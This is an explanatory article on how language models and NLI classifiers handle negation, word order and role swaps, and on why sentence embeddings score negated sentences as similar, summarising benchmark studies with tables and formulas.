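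Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs for each label, and a negation word appears in the hypothesis of 16 contradictions, 3 neutral pairs and 2 entailments. Poliak and colleagues measure how much a word $w$ gives away about a label $l$ as

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

which here is $16/21$, or 76%, for negation words and contradiction. The toy classifier gets those 16 contradictions right, along with the 98 entailments that have no negation word, for a total of 114 out of 300, or 38%. That is only slightly better than the 33% it would get by guessing, so the scores of 54–67% for real hypothesis-only classifiers need many other hints as well.

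During training, though, a model that treats "no" as a sign of contradiction is penalized very little, because only five of the 300 pairs break the rule. Real data are similarly imbalanced. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), only 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs in one MultiNLI training set are entailments that contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Standard models trained on this set tend to do worst on neutral pairs with those words.

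Deleting the easy pairs wouldn't solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word in neutral and entailed pairs, making it a hint for those labels instead. They suggest balancing such words across the labels.

The toy classifier must give the same label to both members of a minimal pair that share a hypothesis and differ only in whether the premise has a "no", as the first and third rows do. When the correct labels differ, it gets at least one wrong, however well it scores on ordinary pairs.

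### Tests built to break the shortcut

From 2018 on, several teams built tests on which the shortcut would fail. The models they tested are now old, but the test designs are still useful.

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues added "and false is not true" to the end of every MultiNLI hypothesis. The addition is always true, so it can't change the correct label, but it contains a "not". The accuracy of six models fell from 64–74% to 40–52%.

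Naik and colleagues also tried adding "and true is true", which has no negation, and accuracy still fell to 47–58%. Most of the drop in the negation test therefore came from adding an odd phrase, and "not" lowered each model's accuracy by a further 3 to 10 points. If the models had treated "not" as a sign of contradiction, most of their extra errors should have been wrong "contradiction" labels, but Hartmann and colleagues report that they were mostly wrong "neutral" labels. The extra words may have made the hypothesis look less like the premise, and models tend to label such pairs neutral.

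Another test by Naik and colleagues used antonyms instead of "not". They replaced one word in a sentence with its antonym, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", and paired the two versions. The six models correctly labelled between 4% and 36% of these pairs as contradictions. Some of the test's labels were wrong, because an antonym doesn't always produce a contradiction. But at least two of three human checkers agreed with the label in 86% of a sample, so wrong labels can't explain such low scores.

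*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018) also changed single words. Its sentences were simpler than SNLI's and used no new vocabulary, but the best systems of the time did poorly on them.

Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, swapped a pair of related words between premise and hypothesis. Swapping antonyms such as "sunset" and "sunrise" leaves a contradiction a contradiction, and the best model's accuracy fell only from 97% to 93%. If one word is more general than the other, the label can change. A caption about a girl hugging her brother on a footbridge entails "A pair of siblings are on a bridge", but swapping "bridge" and "footbridge" makes the hypothesis neutral. When the label changed, the three models were right only 27%, 32% and 51% of the time. The original pairs came from the models' training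 data, so unfamiliar words and sentences can't explain the errors. A medical version of this error would be to conclude from "The patient takes an antibiotic" that the patient takes clindamycin.

#### Adding "not" to real pairs

In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) argued that existing test sets contain too few negations and that a model can often ignore those and still choose the right label. Their benchmark adds "not" to existing pairs, and Hartmann and colleagues counted the label changes in pairs taken from it.

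Truong and colleagues built a harder test, NaN-NLI, for negations that cover less than a clause. It has 258 pairs based on 48 grammar-book premises, such as "He was here not ten minutes ago." They tested RoBERTa, a 2019 model similar to BERT, after training it on MultiNLI. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores (1 is perfect) on ordinary MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation, on Hossain and colleagues' MultiNLI pairs with an added "not", and on NaN-NLI.

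| Correct label | Ordinary pairs with negation | Added "not" | NaN-NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.917 | 0.718 | 0.664 |
| Entailment | 0.834 | 0.656 | 0.648 |
| Neutral | 0.780 | 0.651 | 0.207 |
| All | 0.862 | 0.676 | 0.580 |

The model had the most trouble when "not" combined with a quantity. It got 56% of such cases wrong even after further training on Hossain and colleagues' pairs. Given "Not one, not two, but three of them made the mistake", it wrongly concluded that more than three had made it. It made no errors on sentences like "They are leaving not on Friday but on Saturday".

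On NaN-NLI, the model's errors were mostly wrong predictions of "entailment". The premise and hypothesis in this dataset share nearly all their words, and MultiNLI models tend to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. So a model can be biased towards both "contradiction" and "entailment", and which bias appears depends on the test. The very low neutral score is based on only 44 pairs.

#### When "not" matters and when it doesn't

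Hartmann and colleagues separated negations that affect the label from those that don't. Removing "not" from "The rabbis were not impressed by these signs" changes its meaning, but both versions entail that the rabbis saw the signs. "My grandfather was not a nice man" contradicts "My grandpa was the nicest guy you'll ever meet!", but removing "not" makes the pair neutral. A model that tracks meaning should therefore change its answer about the grandfather when "not" is removed, but keep its answer about the rabbis.

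They took pairs in English, German, French, Bulgarian and Chinese, removed the negations by hand and relabelled the results. They then tested a multilingual version of BERT that had been trained for NLI on English examples only. The table shows its accuracy on English pairs whose correct label changed after the edit, counting only pairs it had labelled correctly before the edit. The last column uses Hossain and colleagues' pairs, in which the edit adds a "not".

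| Change in the correct label | After removing "not" | After adding "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction to entailment | 71.5% | 33.9% |
| Contradiction to neutral | 54.5% | 27.1% |
| Neutral to contradiction | 42.9% | 54.8% |
| Entailment to contradiction | 65.0% | 84.7% |

The model was right 84.7% of the time when adding "not" turned an entailment into a contradiction, but 33.9% of the time when it turned a contradiction into an entailment, which is about what guessing would give. A classifier that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction would produce this pattern.

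The model wasn't relying on the word "not" alone, because it still recognised 65% of the contradictions created by removing one. The removal figures seem to come from small groups, especially for neutral pairs. Results in the other languages mostly showed similar weaknesses. They were worst in Chinese, where only 41% of the pairs that changed from contradiction to entailment were labelled correctly after the edit.

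Removing a "not" that doesn't affect the label provides a second check. In every language except English, this lowered the model's accuracy most on contradictions. Where the model's answer became wrong, its earlier correct answer must have depended on a word irrelevant to the label.

### Newer models and other languages

Later tests use generative models, which learn from far more varied text than NLI pairs. Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Negation*, took pairs from SNLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and dropped the neutral ones. They wrote a negated version of each hypothesis, or an affirmative one if the original was negated, so that each premise supports one version and contradicts the other. They then translated the pairs from English into Czech, German and Ukrainian, and asked nine models whether each hypothesis was true.

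The table shows how often the models gave opposite answers to the two versions, as they always should. Each range covers nine versions of the data: two datasets in four languages, plus a second Czech translation that people had checked.

| Model family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) | 49–81% | 76–89% | 79–95% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5, 7 and 72 billion) | 38–65% | 71–90% | 70–93% |
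| Mistral (12, 22 and 123 billion) | 66–88% | 62–91% | 72–91% |

Larger models generally did better, unlike in the 2023 tests of sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ...". Most of the gain came between the smallest and the middle size. All nine models had gone through instruction training, which may explain the difference from 2023. The measure counts opposite answers even if both are wrong, so it should be read alongside accuracy. Vrabcová and colleagues report that the gap in accuracy between affirmative and negated hypotheses also shrank as models grew. The correlation with model size was strong on the FEVER pairs (0.87 to 0.90) and much weaker on the SNLI pairs (0.15 to 0.40).

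Vrabcová and colleagues attribute that difference to the premises. A FEVER premise is about 50 words of specific facts, while an SNLI premise is a short photo caption that leaves more to common sense. The Qwen models also did suspiciously well on the original English SNLI hypotheses but not on the translations or the negated versions, so the researchers wonder whether Qwen's training data included the test.

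Language seems to matter less than the premise, and the evidence on it is less clear. Nearly all the models were most accurate in English, and negation hurt them most in Czech. But the paper calls the differences between languages significant in one place and not significant in another. On the FEVER pairs, only the gap between Czech and English was significant.

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (November 2026) tests whether seven open models match events before they compare negations, as the formula requires. The models judged claims such as "John visited PlaceA" against one or three statements. Qwen3 8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B scored above 85% on every test. The other four scored below 60% when the statement and the claim described different events, where the right answer was that nobody could tell whether the claim was true. These four presumably detected that only one sentence was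 negated, but not that this was irrelevant.

The better models responded mainly to negation in the relevant statement. With three statements, adding or removing "not" in the relevant one shifted Qwen3 8B's preference between "true" and "false" by 14.3 logits on average, compared with 0.4 for an irrelevant one. For Phi-4 Mini, the shifts were 10.2 and 0.7.

The researchers also copied the activations that seemed to represent whether the claim was negated from one prompt into another. In Qwen3 8B, the answer changed as the formula predicts at least 88% of the time, and 70% of the time for the negation of the statement. The sentences were artificial and all had the same simple form, so this shows that small models can do the basic operation, but not that they do it reliably in ordinary text.

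These are all small models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* covers larger ones, but it negates the question rather than the sentences, so it tests a slightly different skill.

### Contradictions among retrieved passages

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. These passages may contradict each other. For example, a hospital assistant might retrieve one note that lists a penicillin allergy and another that rules it out.

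An NLI classifier can compare passages only two at a time. Twenty passages make 190 pairs, and a separate check of each pair would be slow and expensive. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, therefore gave generative models a whole set of documents at once and asked whether anything in it conflicted. They inserted three kinds of contradiction:

- A self-contradiction is a conflict within one document.
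- A pair contradiction is a conflict between two documents.
- A conditional contradiction needs three documents, because the third makes the other two incompatible. For example, one note may record that a patient has taken warfarin and another that she has taken apixaban. They conflict only if a third note records that she has only ever taken one blood thinner.

The test had 1,867 document sets, 700 of which contained no contradiction. The table shows results for the two larger models when asked directly and when asked to think step by step.

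| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | Pair contradictions found | Self-contradictions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, direct | 90% | 30% | 57% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, step by step | 95% | 57% | 83% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct | 92% | 54% | 89% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 99% | 20% | 49% | 3% |

The models rarely reported a contradiction where there was none, but they missed many real ones. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude and hurt Llama. When asked directly, the smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, found 4% and 1% of contradictions.

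A program that always answered "yes" would be right 62.5% of the time, because that share of the sets contained a contradiction. Of the eight combinations of model and prompt, only Claude 3 Sonnet reasoning step by step (71.0%) and Llama 3.3 70B answering directly (67.9%) did better.

Models found conflicts between two documents much more easily than conflicts inside one. Judging from the overall figures, the two best combinations found about 45% of the conditional contradictions. Models also did better when the conflict involved an important statement. When Claude 3 Sonnet answered directly, it did 19 points better if the conflicting documents were far apart in the set than if they were close together, but this difference almost disappeared with step-by-step reasoning.

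Some of the missed contradictions may not have been real. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote them, and two human experts who checked a sample recognised 84 of 100 self- and pair contradictions but only 17 of 40 conditional ones. Gokul and colleagues take the low conditional rate as a sign that the contradictions were subtle, but it could equally mean that many of the conditional sets never conflicted. In one of their published examples, two documents describe a painter in identical words and a third describes his total devotion to his work. All three can easily be true.

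The models in this test date from 2024, so stronger ones would probably find more conflicts. The larger models were reliable when they reported a conflict, but the low recall still matters for anyone who builds a similar check, because a model that answers "no conflict" may have missed one.

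## Word order: shuffled sentences and swapped roles

"The nurse called the doctor" and "The doctor called the nurse" contain the same words, so a model that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words can't tell them apart. A tester can reorder a sentence in three ways, and a good reader should respond differently to each.

| Reordering | Example | What a good reader does |
|---|---|---|
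| Role swap | The doctor called the nurse. | Changes the answer to "Who made the call?" |
| Reordering that keeps the meaning | The doctor was called by the nurse. | Keeps the answer |
| Random shuffle | Called doctor the nurse the. | Calls the text unclear, or offers a guess and labels it as one |

Moving a clause usually keeps the meaning too. "When the fever rose, the nurse called the doctor" means the same as "The nurse called the doctor when the fever rose".

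A random shuffle is the hardest of the three to score because it has no correct answer. It also rarely tests roles. The five words of the nurse sentence have 60 distinct orders, and the role swap is the only one besides the original that is an ordinary English statement. Researchers have nevertheless relied heavily on shuffles, probably because software can produce thousands of them without anyone writing new labels.

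### A hundred shuffles of each pair

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known shuffle test in *UnNatural Language Inference*. They first considered three ways a systematic NLI model might respond to a sentence pair with shuffled words. A model that treated shuffled text as meaningless would always answer "neutral". A model that failed to interpret the text would spread its answers evenly over the three labels. A model that ignored word order would give the same answer as for the original pair.

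In "UnNatural Language Inference" (2021), Sinha et al. trained several classifiers on MultiNLI, including RoBERTa. They then shuffled the premise and the hypothesis of each test pair separately, 100 times, leaving no word in its original place each time. They dropped pairs with very short sentences, which have too few possible orders.

RoBERTa labelled 90.6% of the MultiNLI test pairs correctly when the words were in order. For 98.7% of the pairs, at least one of the 100 shuffles also drew the correct label. This is the paper's headline figure, and it sounds as if shuffling made the model better. But a model that guesses at random among three labels gets at least one of $q$ shuffles right with probability

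$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^q$$

Guessing at random among three labels would get at least one shuffle right for 98.3% of pairs with 10 shuffles per pair, and for almost 100% with 100 shuffles. RoBERTa's 98.7% is slightly worse than guessing with 100 shuffles, so it is no evidence that the model ignores word order.

Other measures in the paper are much more informative. The table compares RoBERTa's results with what two simple models would score. The last column shows the scores for a model that ignores word order and is as accurate as RoBERTa on the original pairs.

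| Measure | RoBERTa | Random guesser | Model that ignores order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with at least one shuffle labelled correctly | 98.7% | 100% | 90.6% |
| Pairs with more than a third of shuffles labelled correctly | 79.4% | 40–48% | 90.6% |
| Pairs with all 100 shuffles labelled correctly | over 10% | 0% | 90.6% |
| Shuffles labelled correctly, if the original was right | 70.7% | 33% | 100% |
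| Shuffles labelled correctly, if the original was wrong | 38.3% | 33% | 0% |

The range in the second row depends on how the threshold is rounded. The last row covers only pairs for which at least one shuffle received the correct label.

The strongest evidence is in the fourth row. When RoBERTa got a pair right, it also got about seven in ten of the shuffled versions right, twice the rate expected from guessing, and it was usually confident in those answers. But about three in ten shuffles did change a correct answer, which would not happen if the model ignored word order completely.

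The same caution applies to the paper's claim that reordering words greatly improves performance on unfamiliar data. On ANLI, a harder NLI dataset, RoBERTa correctly labeled 45.6% of the pairs in their original order, and 89.7% of the pairs had at least one shuffle that it labeled correctly. As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, finding that shuffle requires knowing the correct label in advance.

They also gave 200 shuffled MultiNLI pairs to two NLI experts, who labelled 58.1% and 37.8% of them correctly. The researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa got right, so the comparison can't show that RoBERTa is better than people at reading shuffled text. But the two experts' scores differed a lot, and one expert could work out many of the answers.

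### Why shuffling costs so little

Many NLI pairs can be labeled correctly without word order. If the premise is about boats near restaurants and the hypothesis is "There are boats close to bars and restaurants", the shared words make entailment a good guess. Shuffling also preserves hints in the hypothesis, such as a "no" that suggests contradiction.

Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI sentence pairs with the words shuffled, then tested it on ordinary pairs. It scored 87.7%, compared with 90.6% after normal training. RoBERTa already knew something about English word order from pretraining on ordinary text, but the result suggests that learning this task requires little information beyond which words appear.

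Shuffling whole words also leaves much of the text intact. *Local Structure Matters Most* (Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) scores disturbed texts on how many pairs of neighbouring characters survive and on how far characters move on average. Shuffling the words of "The scholar is typesetting." into "scholar typesetting is The." moves the characters by 29% of the text's length, but the neighbour score stays at 0.92 out of 1. Swapping neighbouring letters to get "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig." moves them by only 4%, but the neighbour score falls to 0.32.

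They applied about 50 such disturbances to GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. For every type of model they tried, accuracy correlated much more strongly with the neighbour score than with the distance moved. Most earlier shuffling experiments had hardly disturbed the text, as measured by the neighbour score.

The result depends partly on spelling, because shuffling words leaves each word intact. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found similar evidence in recent models. It gave reasoning models shuffled versions of written-out reasoning and asked for the final answer to competition maths problems. The models were right 62–90% of the time when the words were shuffled, but two of them scored 1.3% and 3.3% when the tokens were shuffled, which breaks words apart. The word-shuffled text may have been easy partly because it still contained the answer as an intact number.

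Keeping neighbouring words together also helps, but it only partly explains the results. Sinha and colleagues found that classifiers were more likely to label a shuffle correctly when it kept more of the original pairs of neighbouring words. Among the shuffles that kept the fewest pairs, the newer models still labelled about 66% correctly.

#### Position and meaning in attention

Attention also makes models tolerant of small changes in position. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, examined the raw scores that decide how much one token attends to another in a Llama model. Write $q$ for the numbers of the token that is attending, $k$ for those of the token it attends to, and $d$ for the distance between them. The score is close to a sum of two parts:

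$$w(d, q, k) \approx f(q, d) + g(q, k)$$

The sum of a part that depends on distance and a part that depends on content has a correlation of 0.959 with the actual attention scores. If "doctor" moves two places, the content part doesn't change, so a token that attends to medical professionals can still attend to "doctor".

To see how much this tolerance matters in practice, Han and Ji moved words in research papers by up to five places and asked a model questions about the papers. Its accuracy was 42.5% on the original text, 42.3% with 5% of the words moved, and 37.4% with half moved.

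That is reassuring for a document with a few misplaced words. But an average over long documents is weak evidence about role swaps, because most misplaced words in a long paper don't affect the answer. In a one-line record of who called whom, swapping the two names reverses the answer.

### Same words, different roles

A fairer test uses grammatical sentences whose meaning depends on word order. HANS (McCoy et al., 2019) does this for NLI. It targets three shortcuts that lead a model to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats parts of the premise. The examples in the table are invented.

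| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All the words appear in the premise | The nurse was called by the doctor. | The nurse called the doctor. |
| The words appear next to each other in the premise | The nurse beside the patient fainted. | The patient fainted. |
| The hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise | If the patient has a fever, the nurse calls the doctor. | The patient has a fever. |

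Role swaps are examples of the first shortcut. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a role swap is labeled non-entailment whether the hypothesis is neutral or a contradiction.

Models trained on MultiNLI were nearly always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise and nearly always wrong when it didn't. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) report in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION* that, on the second and third shortcuts, BERT recognised 99.9% and 100% of the true entailments but only 0.6% and 2.7% of the non-entailments, about the same as a model that always answered "entailment".

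PAWS, another test from 2019, applies a similar idea to paraphrase detection. Its sentence pairs share nearly all their words, but many differ in meaning, like "The patient moved from the ward to intensive care" and "The patient moved from intensive care to the ward." Classifiers trained on ordinary paraphrase data did badly on PAWS, but much better after training on PAWS pairs. This suggests that the models could learn to use word order but that ordinary training data rarely required it.

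#### Role swaps inside language models

HANS tests a classifier's answers, whereas *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examines the numbers inside four models: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. It tests whether training on word prediction alone teaches a model these roles. The researchers started with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". For each, they wrote a passive version with the same meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a role swap ("The author saved the lawyer"). Either person could plausibly perform the action, so general knowledge wouldn't reveal the roles.

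In all four models, the original had a higher cosine similarity to the role swap than to the passive. This was also true of most individual sentences, and the researchers estimate that it would be true of 77–91% of such sentences in Llama 2 and at least 95% in BERT. When 117 students rated the similarity of the same kinds of pairs, they judged the passive to be closer to the original than the role swap was, and about as close as a version with synonyms in the same order ("The attorney rescued the writer").

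A measure of overall similarity could miss information that a model stores in only a few of its numbers. The researchers therefore wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained a simple classifier to decide whether two sentences agreed on who gave and who received, and tested it on sentence structures it hadn't seen. The classifier found little evidence of roles in the models' layer outputs. But some attention heads in BERT, the only model whose heads they tested, tracked the roles reliably across structures.

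So at least one of these models extracts the roles, but they affect its representation of the sentence much less than they affect people's judgments. Sentence-embedding models, which compare texts by such representations, have the same problem. The study can't show how often a chatbot would name the wrong caller, because the researchers chose not to ask the models any questions. They also left out instruction-trained models.

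A smaller check suggests that swapping roles does change how a newer model represents a word. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the representations of a word such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B, the median cosine distance between the two representations was 0.22. For words with two unrelated meanings, such as "bank", it was 0.55.

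Some of the 0.22 may be unrelated to roles. Llama processes text from left to right, so when "cat" is the second word, only "The" comes before it, and the model has no information yet about whether the cat will chase or be chased.

### A fault in the models or in the tests

Sinha and colleagues concluded that NLI models don't know syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences, in the way people do. Pham and colleagues found much the same insensitivity to word order but attributed it to the benchmarks, arguing that GLUE doesn't necessarily require syntax. In *Schrödinger's tree*, Kulmizev and Nivre (2022) use these two studies to show that shuffle tests don't settle whether models know syntax. A model that gives the right label for a shuffled sentence may be unable to use word order, or the task may not require it.

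They give two more reasons not to blame the models. An NLI classifier has been trained further, so a shuffle test on it can't establish what the original language model knew. Word order is also only one of the signals of how a sentence fits together. In "chases the cats the dog", the verb form shows that the dog is doing the chasing, because "cats" would need "chase". Finnish marks the roles with word endings, and its words can be moved around freely.

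The objection about benchmarks is persuasive for MultiNLI, because RoBERTa did so well after training on shuffled pairs. It is weaker for HANS, where the correct answers do depend on structure. But a model can also fail on HANS because the shortcut rarely gave wrong answers in its training data. The improvement on PAWS after extra training fits that explanation.

If models couldn't use word order at all, shuffling should barely affect their performance on any task. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, tested this on the task the models were built for, filling in a missing word. They used about 300 sentences in each of five languages and hid one word per sentence. They then shuffled all the words, shuffled only the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), or swapped each word that governs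 another with one of its dependents, such as a verb with its subject. The table shows how often XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, restored the exact word.

| Language | Original order | All words shuffled | Content words shuffled | Governing words exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3% | 0.6% | 16.6% | 7.9% |
| German | 33.8% | 1.3% | 19.5% | 16.8% |
| Spanish | 33.8% | 1.3% | 17.5% | 10.0% |
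| Russian | 29.3% | 1.3% | 14.7% | 7.8% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% |

A full shuffle removed nearly all of the model's accuracy in every language, and a multilingual version of BERT had similar results. Restoring the exact missing word is much harder than choosing one of three labels, and it depends on the words next to the gap. The same kind of model can therefore look insensitive to word order on one task and heavily dependent on it on another.

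Russian marks roles with word endings, as Finnish does, so a reader could still work out some of the meaning of a shuffled Russian sentence. The model's accuracy fell as far in Russian as in English, so it apparently made little use of those endings once the words were shuffled.

Feldman and colleagues conclude that exchanging governing words is especially harmful in English because its word order is fixed. But in English this exchange changed the position of 46% of words, compared with 16% when only the content words moved. In German the figures were 34% and 17%, so some of the difference between the two languages may come from how many words moved.

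Newer models also respond to word order in their internal representations. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far two models agree about which sentences resemble each other. Agreement was 0.47 when both received the same sentences and 0.44 when one received paraphrases, but it fell to 0.22 when one received shuffled sentences. Shuffling lowered agreement only slightly in the first layer, and the drop grew in later layers. Early layers seem to register mainly which words are present, while later layers seem to register how those words fit together.

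#### When unscrambling is a skill

A correct answer to shuffled text could also show competence, if the model has worked out the original order. Sinha and colleagues found hints of this in RoBERTa and similar models, which were more likely to label a shuffled sentence correctly when its words were next to the kinds of words they usually appear with. Older types of classifier did not show this pattern.

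In 2023, researchers at the University of Tokyo reported that GPT-4 could restore sentences almost perfectly even when the letters inside each word were in random order. The words stayed in place, so this is a different skill from restoring word order.

Restoring word order is hard to score because a shuffled sentence often has several valid solutions. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, avoided this problem by using 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which normally have only one accepted order. One Chinese expression, literally "topple state, topple city", describes a very beautiful woman. They gave 12 models all 23 reorderings of each expression and asked for the original and its meaning. The table shows results for six models.

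| Model | Restored, answering directly | Restored, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.1% | 62.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.2% | 24.4% |

People put between 46.5% and 88.6% of the expressions back in order, depending on the script. The models often explained an expression correctly without being able to reorder it, so they could recover the meaning from the characters alone. They reordered 25.2% of the expressions in simplified Chinese but only 5.7% in Korean, whose letters spell out sounds, so a single syllable carries less meaning. These results come from models run between October 2025 and January 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

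Even a perfect unscrambler can't always recover who did what. "Called doctor the nurse the" could equally be "The doctor called the nurse" or "The nurse called the doctor". Similarly, a badly scanned form could jumble "Allergic to penicillin, not aspirin" and "Allergic to aspirin, not penicillin" into the same string. A model that unscrambles such a text can only choose the more familiar version, and the user couldn't tell from a fluent answer that it had guessed. Unscrambling is useful when only one order makes sense, as with "tablet the swallowed patient the", but risky when two do.

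### Training models to reject shuffled text

If a shuffled sentence could mean several things, it may be safest for a model not to answer. To make RoBERTa less confident on such sentences, Sinha and colleagues trained it on MultiNLI together with shuffled pairs, for which it had to assign equal probability to all three labels. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 90%, while the share of pairs for which it labelled at least one shuffle correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%.

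They count this as a large improvement but note that no model came close to 0%. But 0% would be a strange goal on this measure, because a model would have to avoid the correct label on every shuffle, which it could hardly do without knowing that label. The trained model scored about a third on all seven test sets, which is what a model gets if it gives every shuffle the same label. It is therefore probably close to undecided and always chooses the same label.

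Forced Invalidation, the method that Al-Negheimish and colleagues propose, is more direct. It has two steps:

1. Add shuffled copies of training examples, as many as there are ordinary ones, and label them "invalid". Some copies shuffle single words and others shuffle chunks of two or three words.
2. Give the model an additional "invalid" answer and train it on the ordinary and shuffled examples together.

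The table shows how often models trained this way answered "invalid". They were not trained on ANLI. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in DROP, it answers questions about a passage. The researchers shuffled the premise in the NLI sets and the question in DROP.

| Test set | Ordinary text | Three-word chunks shuffled | Two-word chunks shuffled | Single words shuffled |
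|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 1.4% | 94.5% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| ANLI, third round | 1.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| CoLA | 2.3% | 92.7% | 92.4% | 97.9% |
| DROP | 0.2% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

After training to reject shuffled text, the models caught nearly all the shuffles and rarely rejected ordinary text, and their accuracy on ordinary text stayed largely the same. Without this training, BERT classified 185 of 967 CoLA sentences with shuffled three-word chunks as grammatical. Similar training also worked in Arabic.

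The method worked only partly on SWAG, a test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a scene from four choices. When the researchers shuffled the words in the continuations, the model's accuracy fell to about chance, as it should. But shuffling the scene's first sentence had little effect on its answers. The researchers found that a model could choose the right continuation for 60% of the examples without seeing that sentence, so the benchmark was clearly at fault.

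Learning to detect shuffled sentences doesn't by itself teach a model to handle role swaps, because a swapped sentence such as "The doctor called the nurse" is still well formed, so "invalid" is the wrong answer. Forced Invalidation did help indirectly on HANS. BERT's accuracy on non-entailments rose from 0.6% to 38.1% for hypotheses made of neighbouring words from the premise, and from 2.7% to 11.5% for complete clauses, though it still got most of them wrong. On hypotheses that reuse the premise's words in any order, which include role swaps, BERT improved on non-entailments but got worse at recognising true entailments.

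Al-Negheimish and colleagues didn't try the method on clinical notes. Doctors often write in fragments such as "Chest pain none, cough three days", and a model that has learned to reject unusual word order might reject these too. Before using the method on patient records, a developer would need to measure how many genuine notes the model rejects.

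## Why sentence embeddings place opposite sentences close together

Suppose a doctor searches a hospital's records for sentences like "The cancer has spread from lung to liver tissue". Many search tools turn the query and every record into embeddings, score each record by how similar its embedding is to the query's, and return the records with the highest scores. These tools don't compare the sentences word by word, so the difference between "has spread" and "has not spread" affects the results only if it changes the score.

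For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Identical vectors score 1, and perpendicular vectors score 0. Models don't learn their vectors in a way that makes a sentence and its negation score −1.

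Models learn word vectors largely from the contexts in which words appear. "Benign" and "malignant" both follow "the tumour is", and both appear near "biopsy" and "surgeon", so models give them similar vectors. "Liver" and "hepatic" mean the same thing, but "liver" also appears in recipes, while "hepatic" appears almost only in medical writing. Two synonyms can therefore have less similar vectors than two opposites.

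### Counting shared words

The simplest sentence embedding is the sum of the vectors of the sentence's words. Suppose that all the words in a sentence are different, that each word's vector has length 1, and that the vectors of different words are unrelated, with a cosine of 0. Then $u \cdot v$ is just the number of words that two sentences share, and the length of a sentence's vector is the square root of its number of words. For sentences of $n$ and $m$ words that share $k$ of them,

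$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{k}{\sqrt{n m}}$$

Adding "not" to a sentence of $n$ words keeps all $n$ words and adds one, so the score is $n/\sqrt{n(n+1)} = \sqrt{n/(n+1)}$. Replacing one word leaves $n-1$ shared words, so the score is $(n-1)/n$. Reordering keeps every word, so the score is exactly 1. The table shows these scores for the nine-word cancer sentence.

| Edit | Altered sentence | Cosine | Meaning |
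|---|---|---|---|
| Add "not" | The cancer has not spread from lung to liver tissue. | 0.949 | Reversed |
| Use a synonym | The cancer has spread from lung to hepatic tissue. | 0.889 | Kept |
| Swap two words | The cancer has spread from liver to lung tissue. | 1 | Changed |

The synonym, which is the only harmless edit, gets the lowest score.

Treating all words as unrelated, however, underestimates the similarity between sentences that differ by a synonym. If the old and new words have a cosine of $c$, the similarity rises to $(n-1+c)/n$. In a nine-word sentence, synonym replacement gives a higher similarity than negation only if $c$ is above 0.54, and this threshold approaches 0.5 as sentences get longer. The same formula applies to antonyms. If "benign" and "malignant" have a cosine of 0.8, replacing one with the other in a nine-word sentence gives a similarity of 0.978.

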